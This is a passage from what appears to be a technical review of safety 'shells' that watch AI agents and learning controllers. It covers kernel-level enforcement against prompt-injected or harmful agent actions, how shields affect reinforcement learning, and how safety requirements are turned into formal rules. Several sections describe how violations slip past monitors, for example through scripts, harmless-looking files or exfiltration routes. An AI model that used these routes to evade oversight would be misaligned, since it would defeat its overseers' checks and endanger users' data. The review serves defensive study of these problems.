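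ActPlane uses labels on programs and files to enforce rules about data. For example, a program that reads a file of passwords receives a label, which spreads to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can then forbid anything with that label to connect to an outside address. Labels never expire, so ActPlane may eventually restrict programs that no longer hold anything secret.

Unusually, the agent may write some of the rules itself, because "run the tests" means a different command in every project. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts and can only add restrictions to them. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for these preloaded rules. The rules the agent writes help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes.

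They tested ActPlane on 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule, a language model produced two sessions that kept it and three that broke it: one openly, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. The tested agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, then continued from there:

| Shell | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
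|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns applied to each call | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The tool-level shells did about as well as ActPlane on open violations but caught almost none of those hidden behind a harmless-looking file. ActPlane's overall score was 77.4% with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in place of Qwen.

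ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations whether or not agents got an explanation, but agents went on to comply in 98% of the detected cases when they got one and in 31% when they got a bare error. This gap overstates the safety benefit of explanations, because the scoring counts a violation that the kernel stopped as a failure if the agent does not change course afterwards. A language model did the scoring, and Zheng and colleagues agreed with it in every case they reviewed.

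ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, nearly always because the model that translated the rules had made them too broad. When that model could revise its rules after seeing the 28 missed violations, ActPlane caught 26 of them. As with the contracts learned from AgentDojo's attacks, this was a second attempt at the same cases.

Zheng and colleagues then tested ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that each ask the agent for something with a harmful side effect, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without a shell, the agent caused the harm in 106 tasks. With rules that a language model wrote in advance from each task description, the number fell to 28. The shell also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had already handled safely. Because the task description includes the harmful request, the rule-writing model could infer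 much of what to forbid. It would not have this information if the harmful instruction were hidden in a web page. In the remaining 28 tasks, the harm was in the content of a message or file, or occurred inside another service, and ActPlane does not monitor either.

Results on ordinary programming were more modest. Of the 217 tasks in the coding benchmark OctoBench, 21 had requirements that ActPlane could check. Scores rose by about 10 points for carrying out the user's request but by only 3 for following the rules.

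### The price of checking every file access

ActPlane lengthened a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, which involves constantly opening files and starting programs, took up to 8.4% longer with 100 rules. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports ActPlane slowdowns of 33% to 179%, but its test programs did almost nothing except open, read and close files, whereas an agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model.

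ContractWarden, their own system, does less than ActPlane and slowed the same programs by 12 to 62%. A person chooses one of three settings for each listed file or folder: allow, deny, or "no egress", which lets the agent read the data but cuts off its network access from then on. A language model may suggest the settings, but only the person can confirm them, and the agent's program cannot start until the kernel has them in place. If the agent reads a customer list marked "no egress" and copies it into a second file, any supervised program that reads the copy also loses network access. The agent cannot lift the restriction, even if the data turn out to be harmless.

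Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests of such behaviour and ran each 30 times. ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. This is good evidence that the kernel carries out the settings as intended, but the tests did not include a language-model agent, so they do not measure how often the restrictions would interfere with real work.

### Newer models and live attacks

Most of ContrAgent's results come from models that were well behind the leading ones by the end of 2026. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) used newer models in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*: GLM-5.2, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their shell, Argus, also works in the kernel, but it derives its policy from the user's request, so nobody has to write rules for each task. When a program does something that doesn't fit the request, Argus ends only that program, gives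 the agent the reason, and lets the agent continue until the number of interventions reaches a fixed limit.

The benchmark had 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones, with live agents and real commands. Argus stopped between 61% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, and 74% on average. The agents kept 97 to 98% of their ability to complete tasks. ContrAgent's safety on SOPBench did not depend on the model in this way. One likely reason for the difference is that Argus uses fixed checks only for common behaviour and has to interpret the meaning of the rest, which it can get wrong.

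Tether, the shell that tries out each command on a disposable copy of the file system, had better reported results. Sistla and colleagues replayed sessions from two benchmarks in which coding agents pursue a harmful side task. Using the same 24 rules for every task, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. Two thirds of the false blocks occurred because the agent edited protected system files without the user asking for it, for instance while installing software.

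Sistla and colleagues left out sessions with actions that Tether could not trace, and attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges, so the perfect score does not cover them. On one of the benchmarks they also tested Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model. It caught 87% of the same attacks and blocked 35% of harmless sessions. With the policy in its instructions, it caught 82% and blocked 15%. Auto Mode might have caught some of the excluded attacks, but the comparison did not test this.

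### What each layer can observe

The costs in this table come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of scale:

| Shell | What it observes | What escapes it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Tool calls, their arguments, results and order | Actions inside scripts, the meaning of free text | 0.1–0.6 ms per call |
| VIGIL | The same, checked against a skill's written rules | Actions inside scripts, rules lost in translation | 4.4 s per session |
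| ActPlane | Programs, files and network connections | Contents of files and messages, effects inside other services | 2–8% more running time |
| ContractWarden | Use of listed files and the spread of their data | Unlisted files | 12–62% more time for constant file access |

For the refund agent, the two levels complement each other. ContrAgent can compare a 50-dollar refund with the 42-dollar limit because the amount is an argument of the tool call. ActPlane would observe only a connection to the payment company, without the amount. But if the agent wrote a script that contacted the payment company directly, ContrAgent would observe a request to run a script, while ActPlane could block the connection. A shop could therefore use the kernel to block every route to the payment company except the refund tool, and use the contract to check calls to that tool. This is one practical way to achieve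 the complete mediation that the proofs about shells assume.

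## How training changes the way the AI and the shell work together

Most of the tests described so far used an AI component that had finished training. Many developers keep training theirs, often with the shell switched on, because a robot that learns by trial and error would otherwise break things. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more. The shell then affects what the AI learns, which in turn changes the situations the shell must handle.

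### Why a shielded AI may not learn the rule

Suppose a network that is learning to drive commands the car to accelerate towards an obstacle, but the shell brakes instead and the car stops safely. If the training software credits this result to the network's command, the network learns that accelerating there was fine.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a shell need not reduce performance. The proof assumes a perfect shell, which blocks only the actions that lead out of the recoverable states. For the learning program, such a shell is part of the environment, so choosing a forbidden action has the same effect, and earns the same reward, as choosing its replacement. Whatever the AI does behind the shell therefore results in safe behavior, and the shell leaves behavior that is already safe unchanged,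 so the best score behind the shell equals the best score that any safe controller could reach. In two simulated driving tasks, the shell tested each action by simulating the fallback that would follow it. This prevented every violation during training, and the resulting networks scored at least as well as networks trained without a shell.

The AI can come to depend on the shell because a forbidden action and its replacement earn the same reward. Training therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer the replacement, and it can reach the best possible score while constantly proposing forbidden actions. This is harmless only as long as the shell works perfectly. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may break the rule if the shield was computed from a model whose possible transitions differ from the real ones.

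### Taking the shield off a trained agent

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured this dependence with a two-player version of the game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. Before each crossing, the shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next 15 steps for each direction and blocks the directions that are too risky.

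The researchers trained agents for 270,000 steps in four ways. One agent had no shield and learned from its losses, which cost 100 points each. Another had a strict shield that blocked any risk above 1%. The last two had "informed" shields, which also assigned a penalty of 100 points to each blocked direction, so that the agent could learn about a dangerous move without making it. One informed shield was strict and the other blocked only risks above 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one. For agents whose rewards encouraged risky attacks, the results were:

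| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the way an agent had been trained made little difference to its performance. Without the shield, the agent that had crashed during training did best, and the penalty closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is harder to learn from than a crash because it applies to a move that might cause a collision several steps later, whereas a crash penalises the move that directly caused it. They conclude that an agent trained behind a shield still needs one afterwards.

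Training without a shield was a realistic option in a computer game, where crashes have little consequence, but it would not be for a car on a public road.

### How penalties reduce dependence

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the shell. Even within one set-up, only some seeds produced dependent agents.

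In one group of two-dimensional docking experiments, agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of trials with the shell and 34% without it. Agents penalised for each intervention docked in 73% of trials with the shell and 46% without it. In three dimensions, the penalised agents docked about equally often with the shell (89%) and without it (92%). The pendulum agents in the same group never became dependent on the shell.

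However, success rates can hide an agent's dependence on the shell. With a different type of shell, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of trials when the shell was active and 83% when it was removed. But without the shell, they broke the speed limits in an average of 155 steps per trial, compared with about one step for agents trained with the penalty.

How the training software records an intervention also matters. When Hamilton and colleagues replaced the agent's action in the training data with the shell's correction, the agents never docked, and the shell had to intervene at almost every step. Across all the experiments, the most reliable method was to train with no shell and penalise violations. If violations during training are unacceptable, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a shell and penalising the agent for interventions.

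The size of the penalty also makes a large difference. In Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the network's command and the corrected one, multiplied by a chosen weight. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. Its average score, out of a possible 250, was:

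| Training | Score with the shell | Score without the shell |
|---|---|---|
| No shell, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Shell, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Shell, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Shell, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Shell, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

A penalty weight of 10 removed most of the AI's dependence on the shell with little loss of performance, although scores without the shell varied widely. Without the shell, every version broke the safety limits, including those with high scores, but larger penalties made violations less frequent.

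The first row shows the opposite problem, where a network that has never trained with the shell does worse with one. The network keeps steering towards a limit and the shell keeps pushing it back, so the drone flies jerkily. In tests on a real drone, training with the shell and a penalty raised the score from 264 to 316, out of a possible 375. Training with a penalty for violations but no shell gave a score of 312.

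### Removing the shield gradually

Developers may want to remove a shield that is too cautious. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared two ways of doing this in six simulated tasks where the agent has incomplete information about its own position or that of others. After 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The average numbers of violations per task were:

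| Shield | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

During gradual removal, the agent occasionally experiences the bad result of a forbidden action while the shield still prevents most of them.

Unlike in Snake, even the agents that lost their shield suddenly did better than those that never had one, probably because rewards were rare in these tasks. In one maze, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one survived for about 47 and reached the goal. The shield therefore helped the agents learn what earned a reward. Five violations are still too many if each is a serious accident, and Carr and colleagues propose removing the shield where a violation would be unfortunate but not critical to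 safety.

Newer work has focused on making shields easier to use during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, which connects shields to standard training software. In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. In a second demonstration, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and only the shielded version learned to do so. The researchers did not remove the shields after training, so the results don't show whether the agents had come to depend on them.

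In *Learning When to Act* (2026), training without the shell's corrections and the associated penalty produced worse controllers for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor. The experiment removed both together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

The shell can also change during training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from a model learned from data and guarantees a chosen level of safety, with a stated confidence, during and after learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield as new data arrive. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because the shield can become less cautious about an action only after the agent has tried it.

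### How a better driver can make a car less safe

Testing the AI and the shell separately would be convenient. Suppose a controller causes a dangerous situation once every 10,000 kilometres, and the shell prevents 99% of the resulting crashes. The car should then crash once every million kilometres, and engineers can measure the two rates with far less driving than measuring the crash rate directly would take. After retraining the controller, they would only have to measure its error rate again.

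This reasoning assumes that the shell still prevents 99% of crashes after the update. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show why that can be wrong. The share of crashes that a shell prevents, called its coverage, depends on which mistakes the controller makes. In the following invented example, each error causes a crash unless the shell catches it:

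| Controller | Errors the shell catches | Errors the shell misses | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| After training, no new errors | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| After training, some new errors | 10 | 15 | 40% | 15 |

In the second row, training has removed 80% of the controller's errors, but only errors that the shell already caught, so the car is no safer. In the third row, the controller makes 75% fewer errors than before training, but five of them are new errors that the shell misses, and crashes rise by half, to 15. An engineer who assumed that coverage was still 90% would expect only 2.5. The car becomes less safe only if the number of missed errors rises, so coverage can fall without making the car more dangerous.

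Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and the shell, a conventional program, detected obstacles with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic. They let the network drive without the shell until it crashed or reached its destination. If it crashed, they replayed the drive with the shell's braking enabled for the last two seconds before the crash.

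The fifth version was the best driver, but the car was safer with the second:

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without the shell | Coverage | Crashes per km with the shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

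The difference in normal traffic could be due to chance, but with twice as many vehicles, the shielded car crashed 18% more often with the better driver. Across all four traffic conditions, the fifth version averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the shell. An estimate based on the second version's coverage would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The shell still made every version of the network safer, and the car crashed less with the fifth version than with the first. Without the shell, however, all the versions crashed every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues therefore offer their result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real cars. Their replay method also left out crashes that the shell might cause, such as a rear-end collision after unnecessary braking.

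### Keeping the pair safe through updates

These results add three requirements for how the AI and the shell work together when the AI keeps learning. Developers have to feed breaches back into training, measure breaches as well as accidents, and reassess the AI and the shell together after each update. The evidence comes from games, simulated machines and a small drone, not from language-model agents.

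Researchers have tested the feedback requirement most thoroughly. Penalties for interventions often reduced dependence on the shell, but they did not make it safe to remove. Penalties may also have a side effect, because they teach the AI to avoid only the errors that the shell catches. If a shop penalised its refund agent for every blocked call, the agent might learn to keep refunds below 42 dollars, but it would not learn to avoid sending 40 dollars to a stranger's account, which the contract allows. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a shell's alerts would further reduce the shell's coverage, but they have not tested this. Developers therefore also need to train on errors found by other means, such as human reviewers or a simulator that records every car's true position.

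Accident counts alone can make a system look safer than it is, because they don't show how often the AI relied on its shell or how often the shell had no good option. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated car had no collisions in 2,304 training episodes and 1,188 test episodes. The shell still intervened in 1.6% of the training steps and in 0.6 to 4.3% of steps in the final tests, depending on the passenger settings. In 49 steps across training and testing, it found no acceptable action and fell back on its best effort. The car also exceeded its normal limits on motion in 106 steps.

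The number of interventions is an incomplete count of breaches, however, because it leaves out those the shell misses. A falling number may mean that the AI has improved or its errors have moved to where the shell can't detect them. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that help tell these apart: how much safety the monitor adds, how much danger remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its task. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the added safety shrank as the driver improved, while the remaining danger grew between the driver's second and fifth versions.

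Joint reassessment takes the most work of the three requirements, especially for developers who update their networks often. Terrosi and colleagues showed why it is necessary, but they did not test how much driving reassessment would require for a car that rarely crashes. A shell with a mathematical proof, such as the one Prebet and colleagues built for highway driving, avoids part of this work, because retraining the network cannot reduce the shell's coverage while the proof's assumptions hold. But a retrained network may take the car more often into conditions where those assumptions fail, such as wet roads.

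## When a requirement is easy enough to state as a contract

A contract gives no protection against a danger left out of it, however good the proof or the training. An engineer working from a company's handbook or a list of hazards therefore has to decide which requirements can become contract rules. Even in theory, a shell that checks each action as it comes can exactly enforce only safety properties. In practice, many requirements cannot become rules for more ordinary reasons, such as a missing number or a fact that the shell cannot look up.

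### Five questions about a requirement

Five questions separate most of the easy requirements from the hard ones:

- Can the shell observe the relevant facts? A shell that checks tool calls can read the amount of a refund, but not what a script does after it starts.
- Does one event decide the matter, or does the shell need the history? A limit on a single refund takes one comparison. A limit on the day's refunds takes a running total.
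- Are all names and limits explicit? "Run the tests first" does not say which command runs the tests, and "no large refunds" gives no amount.
- Does the rule need a judgement of meaning? No fixed calculation can decide whether a message is polite or a claim is misleading.
- Is there a safe response to a breach? Refusing a payment usually does little harm, while stopping a car on a railway crossing may do a great deal.

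The least serious of these difficulties is a rule that depends on past events, because a counter or a small automaton can usually track them. If a rule lacks a name or limit, the engineer can ask whoever wrote it. If it depends on a fact the shell cannot observe, the engineer may need to add a sensor or redesign a tool. If it requires a judgement of meaning, the shell must rely on a fallible judge that can miss violations and block acceptable actions.

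The table applies the questions to two easy requirements and two hard ones. The airline rules come from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). The rule about "main", the principal version of a software project, comes from a survey by Zheng and colleagues, who developed ActPlane.

| Requirement | Observable facts? | History? | Explicit names and limits? | Judgement of meaning? | Safe response? |
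|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers may cancel only their own tickets | Yes, if the shell can read the booking | No | Yes | No | Refuse the cancellation |
| Never push (upload) changes directly to "main" | Yes, from inside the operating system | No | Yes | No | Refuse, and let the agent use another branch |
| Offer no compensation unless the customer explicitly asks | Only as text | Yes, the conversation so far | No, "explicitly" is open | Yes | Withhold the payment, though the agent may already have promised it |
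| Do not hit a pedestrian | Only through perception | Yes, to estimate movement | Only after someone adds braking rates and reaction times | Yes, to recognise a pedestrian | Brake, if there is still time |

The ticket rule becomes a single check that the customer's identity matches the name on the booking. The original cancellation tool received only the ticket number, so Hong and colleagues had to add a field for the customer's identity. In their version the agent fills in this field, so a shell designed not to rely on the agent should take the identity from the login record instead.

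The compensation rule is too vague to program as written. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply consists of exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that without error. But a customer who writes "my flight was six hours late and I want something for it" has asked for compensation, and would get nothing until the agent explained which word to type. The shop or airline has to decide whether the certainty is worth annoying customers.

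To protect pedestrians, engineers already replace "do not hit anyone" with a rule about speed and distance, which the shell can calculate. The rest of the requirement depends on the assumption that perception reports people correctly. Many hard requirements split like this into a part that a program can check and a part that somebody has to assure by other means, which is easy to forget once the checkable part is working.

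### How many real rules are easy

Programmers on many software projects now write a file of instructions for their coding agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Zheng and colleagues collected 84 such files from 64 popular public projects and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 (about 64%) were rules that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. The others only described the project. A language model did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

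| What a checker must examine | Example from the survey | Share of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only meaning or style | Always explain your reasoning before changes | 17% |
| The contents of files | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another | 38% |
| A single event | Never push to main directly | 29% |
| Several events | Run the full test suite before committing | 16% |

Of the rules, 83%, or 1,127, concerned something that software can observe. Only 26.4% of those could be applied without further context. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full test suite. The remaining 9.4% depended on the task at hand, like a rule that forbids updating other people's code libraries without approval. Among the rules that involve several events, 95% required project or task context.

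By these figures, about 298 of the 1,361 rules (22%) were ready to enforce as written. The published percentages imply that some 217 of those concerned the contents of files, which are mostly a matter for tools that check programming style. That leaves only about 80 rules, 6% of the total, that governed an action and named everything a shell that checks actions would need. Missing context is usually easy to find, though. A programmer who knows the project can supply the test command in seconds, and ActPlane lets the agent look it up.

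Hong and colleagues studied benchmarks instead of working projects, reviewing 80 that test the safety or security of agents that use tools. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety requirements and was expected to follow common sense. A further 24% gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven benchmarks stated rules precisely enough to verify.

An unstated rule can be impossible to recover afterwards. One benchmark for sales software contains two nearly identical questions about whether a potential customer counts as a promising lead. The agent is supposed to refuse to answer one, to protect privacy, but answer the other. Hong and colleagues could not find a rule that fitted both.

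They then classified the requirements in two of the benchmarks with precise rules, and added a third policy for an assistant that handles medical records. Language models wrote this third policy, partly by listing possible hazards and deriving a requirement from each.

| Policy | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable by ordinary program code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
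| CAR-bench, a voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments, asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue, or sending a prewritten message. The other five, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or data tracking. The requirements that could not be enforced concerned tone, not inventing information, leading a conversation through set steps, and common sense.

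"Enforceable" here means that someone with the right knowledge could write the check. Hong and colleagues could not write it for ten of the 34 medical requirements because they did not know, for example, which dosage units are appropriate for each drug. Those rules pass on the question of meaning, but they fail on the question of explicit limits until a pharmacist fills in a table.

Whether a requirement can be written as a contract also depends on what the shell can look up, however precise the requirement is. For their tests on τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 contract rules covering three kinds of customer service. They included only rules that ContrAgent could decide from the names of tools, their arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that needed facts from the company's database. Hong and colleagues let their checks read the database, so they could include a rule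 against cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken.

### How far the samples generalise

Neither survey supports a general statement such as "three quarters of safety requirements are enforceable". Zheng and colleagues chose popular projects and prioritised AI-agent software begun after 2025, whose developers probably think more than most about how to instruct an agent. The enforceable share could be quite different for a hospital's or a bank's rules. Hong and colleagues studied benchmarks, whose designers needed rules they could score, and this favours rules that a program can check. The medical policy is the only one of the three that began partly from hazards, and it had the lowest share of enforceable requirements, even though the language model had been told to write verifiable rules for part of it.

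In both studies, a large share of the written rules needs no judgement of meaning. But 19% of the observable rules in the software projects depended on what had happened earlier, compared with about 5% of the enforceable rules in the benchmarks. The difference may come from the tools. An airline's cancellation tool does one thing, and the airline's database already records earlier events, so a single lookup is often enough. A coding agent works through general commands, and nothing records whether the tests ran after the last change unless the protection shell does.

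Both counts also weight every rule equally. In the survey of software projects, a preference about variables counts as much as a rule that data from a password file must never reach the network. A contract that covers 90% of a company's rules could still omit the one whose violation would ruin the company. For a safety decision, the engineer needs to rank the requirements by possible harm, then ask the five questions about them, starting with the highest-ranked.

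### People misread formal rules

A requirement can pass all five questions and still go wrong when someone writes it as a formula. Researchers often recommend temporal logic because they say people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made a similar claim about formal specifications, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

Siu and colleagues ran that test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They used signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic in ContrAgent that adds numerical measurements and time limits, as in "the speed stays below 10 for the next five seconds". Participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say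 whether no plan could meet the specification or some plan could meet it and still lose.

On average, participants answered 45% of cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have averaged about 50%. The participants were biased toward that answer. They did well on valid specifications but were usually wrong about the ones that allowed blue to lose, which a safety review is meant to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

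Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly, and the experienced participants were just as confident when wrong as when right. Presenting the formulas as indented English text produced no detectable improvement, although participants preferred it. The game was new to everybody and mistakes had no serious consequences, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of how often a professional reviewer would err. The bias towards approval is harder to dismiss because it also appeared in earlier experiments with other formal languages.

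Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic after two of them noticed that a speaker at a research colloquium had explained it incorrectly and nobody in the audience had objected. They tested students who had just learned the logic and researchers who already knew it:

| Participants | Wrong when translating English into logic | Wrong when translating logic into English |
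|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The questions were short, usually about two or three lights on a panel, but the researchers still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong. The most common error in all three groups was leaving out an "always". The refund agent's rule, for example, should be "always, if the action is a refund, its amount is at most 42 dollars". Without "always", the rule has no temporal operator, so it applies only to the first action of the session. If the agent begins by looking up the order, it can then refund 5,000 dollars without violating the rule.

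Many participants also gave "until" its everyday meaning and overlooked that q has to happen for "p until q" to hold.

### How a faulty controller was proved safe

A theorem prover catches errors in reasoning, but it doesn't check whether the model of the world is correct. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) shows how an error in the model let a dangerous driving controller pass, even though the prover worked correctly. The prover was KeYmaera X, which was also used for the highway proofs described earlier.

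Their system has the same parts as the braking example. An unspecified driving program requests an acceleration, and a safety controller, which is the shell, checks the request and can brake instead. The car must never pass the position of an obstacle. The faulty shell tests only whether the car could reach the obstacle before the next check, even at full acceleration, and not whether the car could still stop afterwards.

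Suppose the car is stopped 1 metre from the obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s², and the shell checks once per second. The driving program requests 1.8 m/s², and the shell approves because even full acceleration would move the car exactly 1 metre before the next check. One second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs v²/(2b) = 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left.

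The proof succeeded because the model reapplied a reasonable-sounding assumption at every check. Selvaraj and colleagues assumed that an obstacle is always at least one braking distance away, since no controller can avoid one that appears directly in front of a moving car. When the car was at 0.9 metres, the model allowed only obstacle positions from 1.44 metres onwards, and the obstacle could no longer be at 1 metre. In effect, the obstacle moved away whenever the car came too close, so the proof never covered an obstacle that stayed where it was.

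Selvaraj and colleagues exclude this error by adding a condition to the proof. Every proof about a repeating system uses an invariant, a statement that remains true from one check to the next. The condition is that whenever the invariant holds, the surroundings must be free to do certain ordinary things, such as leaving the obstacle in place. The original proof used the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which fails the condition. An invariant that meets it is "the car can still stop before the obstacle", which defines a recoverable state. Selvaraj and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that an invariant meeting the condition rules out this kind of false proof. In simple models, giving the surroundings the option of doing nothing is enough.

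A different assumption produced another false proof for the same faulty shell. The model included a design requirement that the driving program never request an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance before the next check. Under that assumption, the shell never receives a bad request, so the proof doesn't establish how it would handle one. This error is especially tempting when protecting an AI component, because it assumes the good behaviour that the shell exists to replace. ContrAgent's format makes the error harder to commit, since its assumptions may refer only to what the agent's surroundings determine.

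In extreme cases, the assumptions contradict each other and exclude every possible behaviour. Any guarantee is then true, including "the car never moves" and "the car never stops".

### Translating plain language with checks

Few people who write company policies know temporal logic, so several systems use a language model to translate policies into it. In ContrAgent, the model turns a sentence into a formula with blanks, such as "no [X] until [Y]". A fixed program fills the blanks with predicates from a set vocabulary, in this example "the tool is refund" and "an approval is on record". The software then translates the formula back into plain language, and a person compares the result with the original sentence.

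In the tests by Greenman and colleagues, people made roughly half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, so it makes sense to have the person read formulas rather than write them. But a back-translation that merely repeats the words "no refund until approval" would hide the misunderstanding about "until", so it needs to state that an approval must also occur. Even a clear English version may not be enough. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did no better with English text because they struggled to foresee everything a rule permits, and a reviewer can likewise confirm that a formula matches its sentence without noticing that the sentence allows ten refunds in a row.

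Direct evidence for the method is thin. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to help write the contracts for their experiments, and people inspected the contracts before use. Their good results are thus for reviewed contracts, and they leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also warns that language models make errors when they translate requirements into this logic and need careful human supervision. It describes efficiently checking whether a set of such requirements is consistent as an open problem, which it sets out to address.

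*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks on a policy translated from text into formal rules. The paper's system, FORGE, uses rules in Datalog, a language from database research for stating the conditions under which something follows. The coverage check tests whether each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule that represents it. The faithfulness check tests whether the text justifies each formal rule.

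The paper's example is a ban on sending information to an outside recipient if the message is influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data. The formal rule needs all three conditions. If the translator drops "outside", the shell also blocks messages between colleagues, and someone will soon complain. If the translator adds a fourth condition, such as that the message has an attachment, the shell allows leaks in messages without one, and nobody may notice for months. Both versions would pass a check of coverage alone, since a rule for the requirement exists, so finding the error requires comparing the individual conditions.

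Once the rules are in Datalog, other programs can look for contradictions and redundant rules, or work out when the policy would allow a sensitive action. Palumbo and colleagues stress that the translation still has no formal guarantee, and that the shell cannot restore a condition the policy omits. Their experiments measured how well finished policies worked but did not measure how many translation errors the checks found.

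Vacuity tests detect rules that can never fail or never apply. Of these remedies, they probably have the best evidence behind them, because *Bounded Loops* reports vacuous checks in reviewed code. The condition from Selvaraj and colleagues extends the idea to physical models. A rule that states slightly the wrong requirement still passes these tests.

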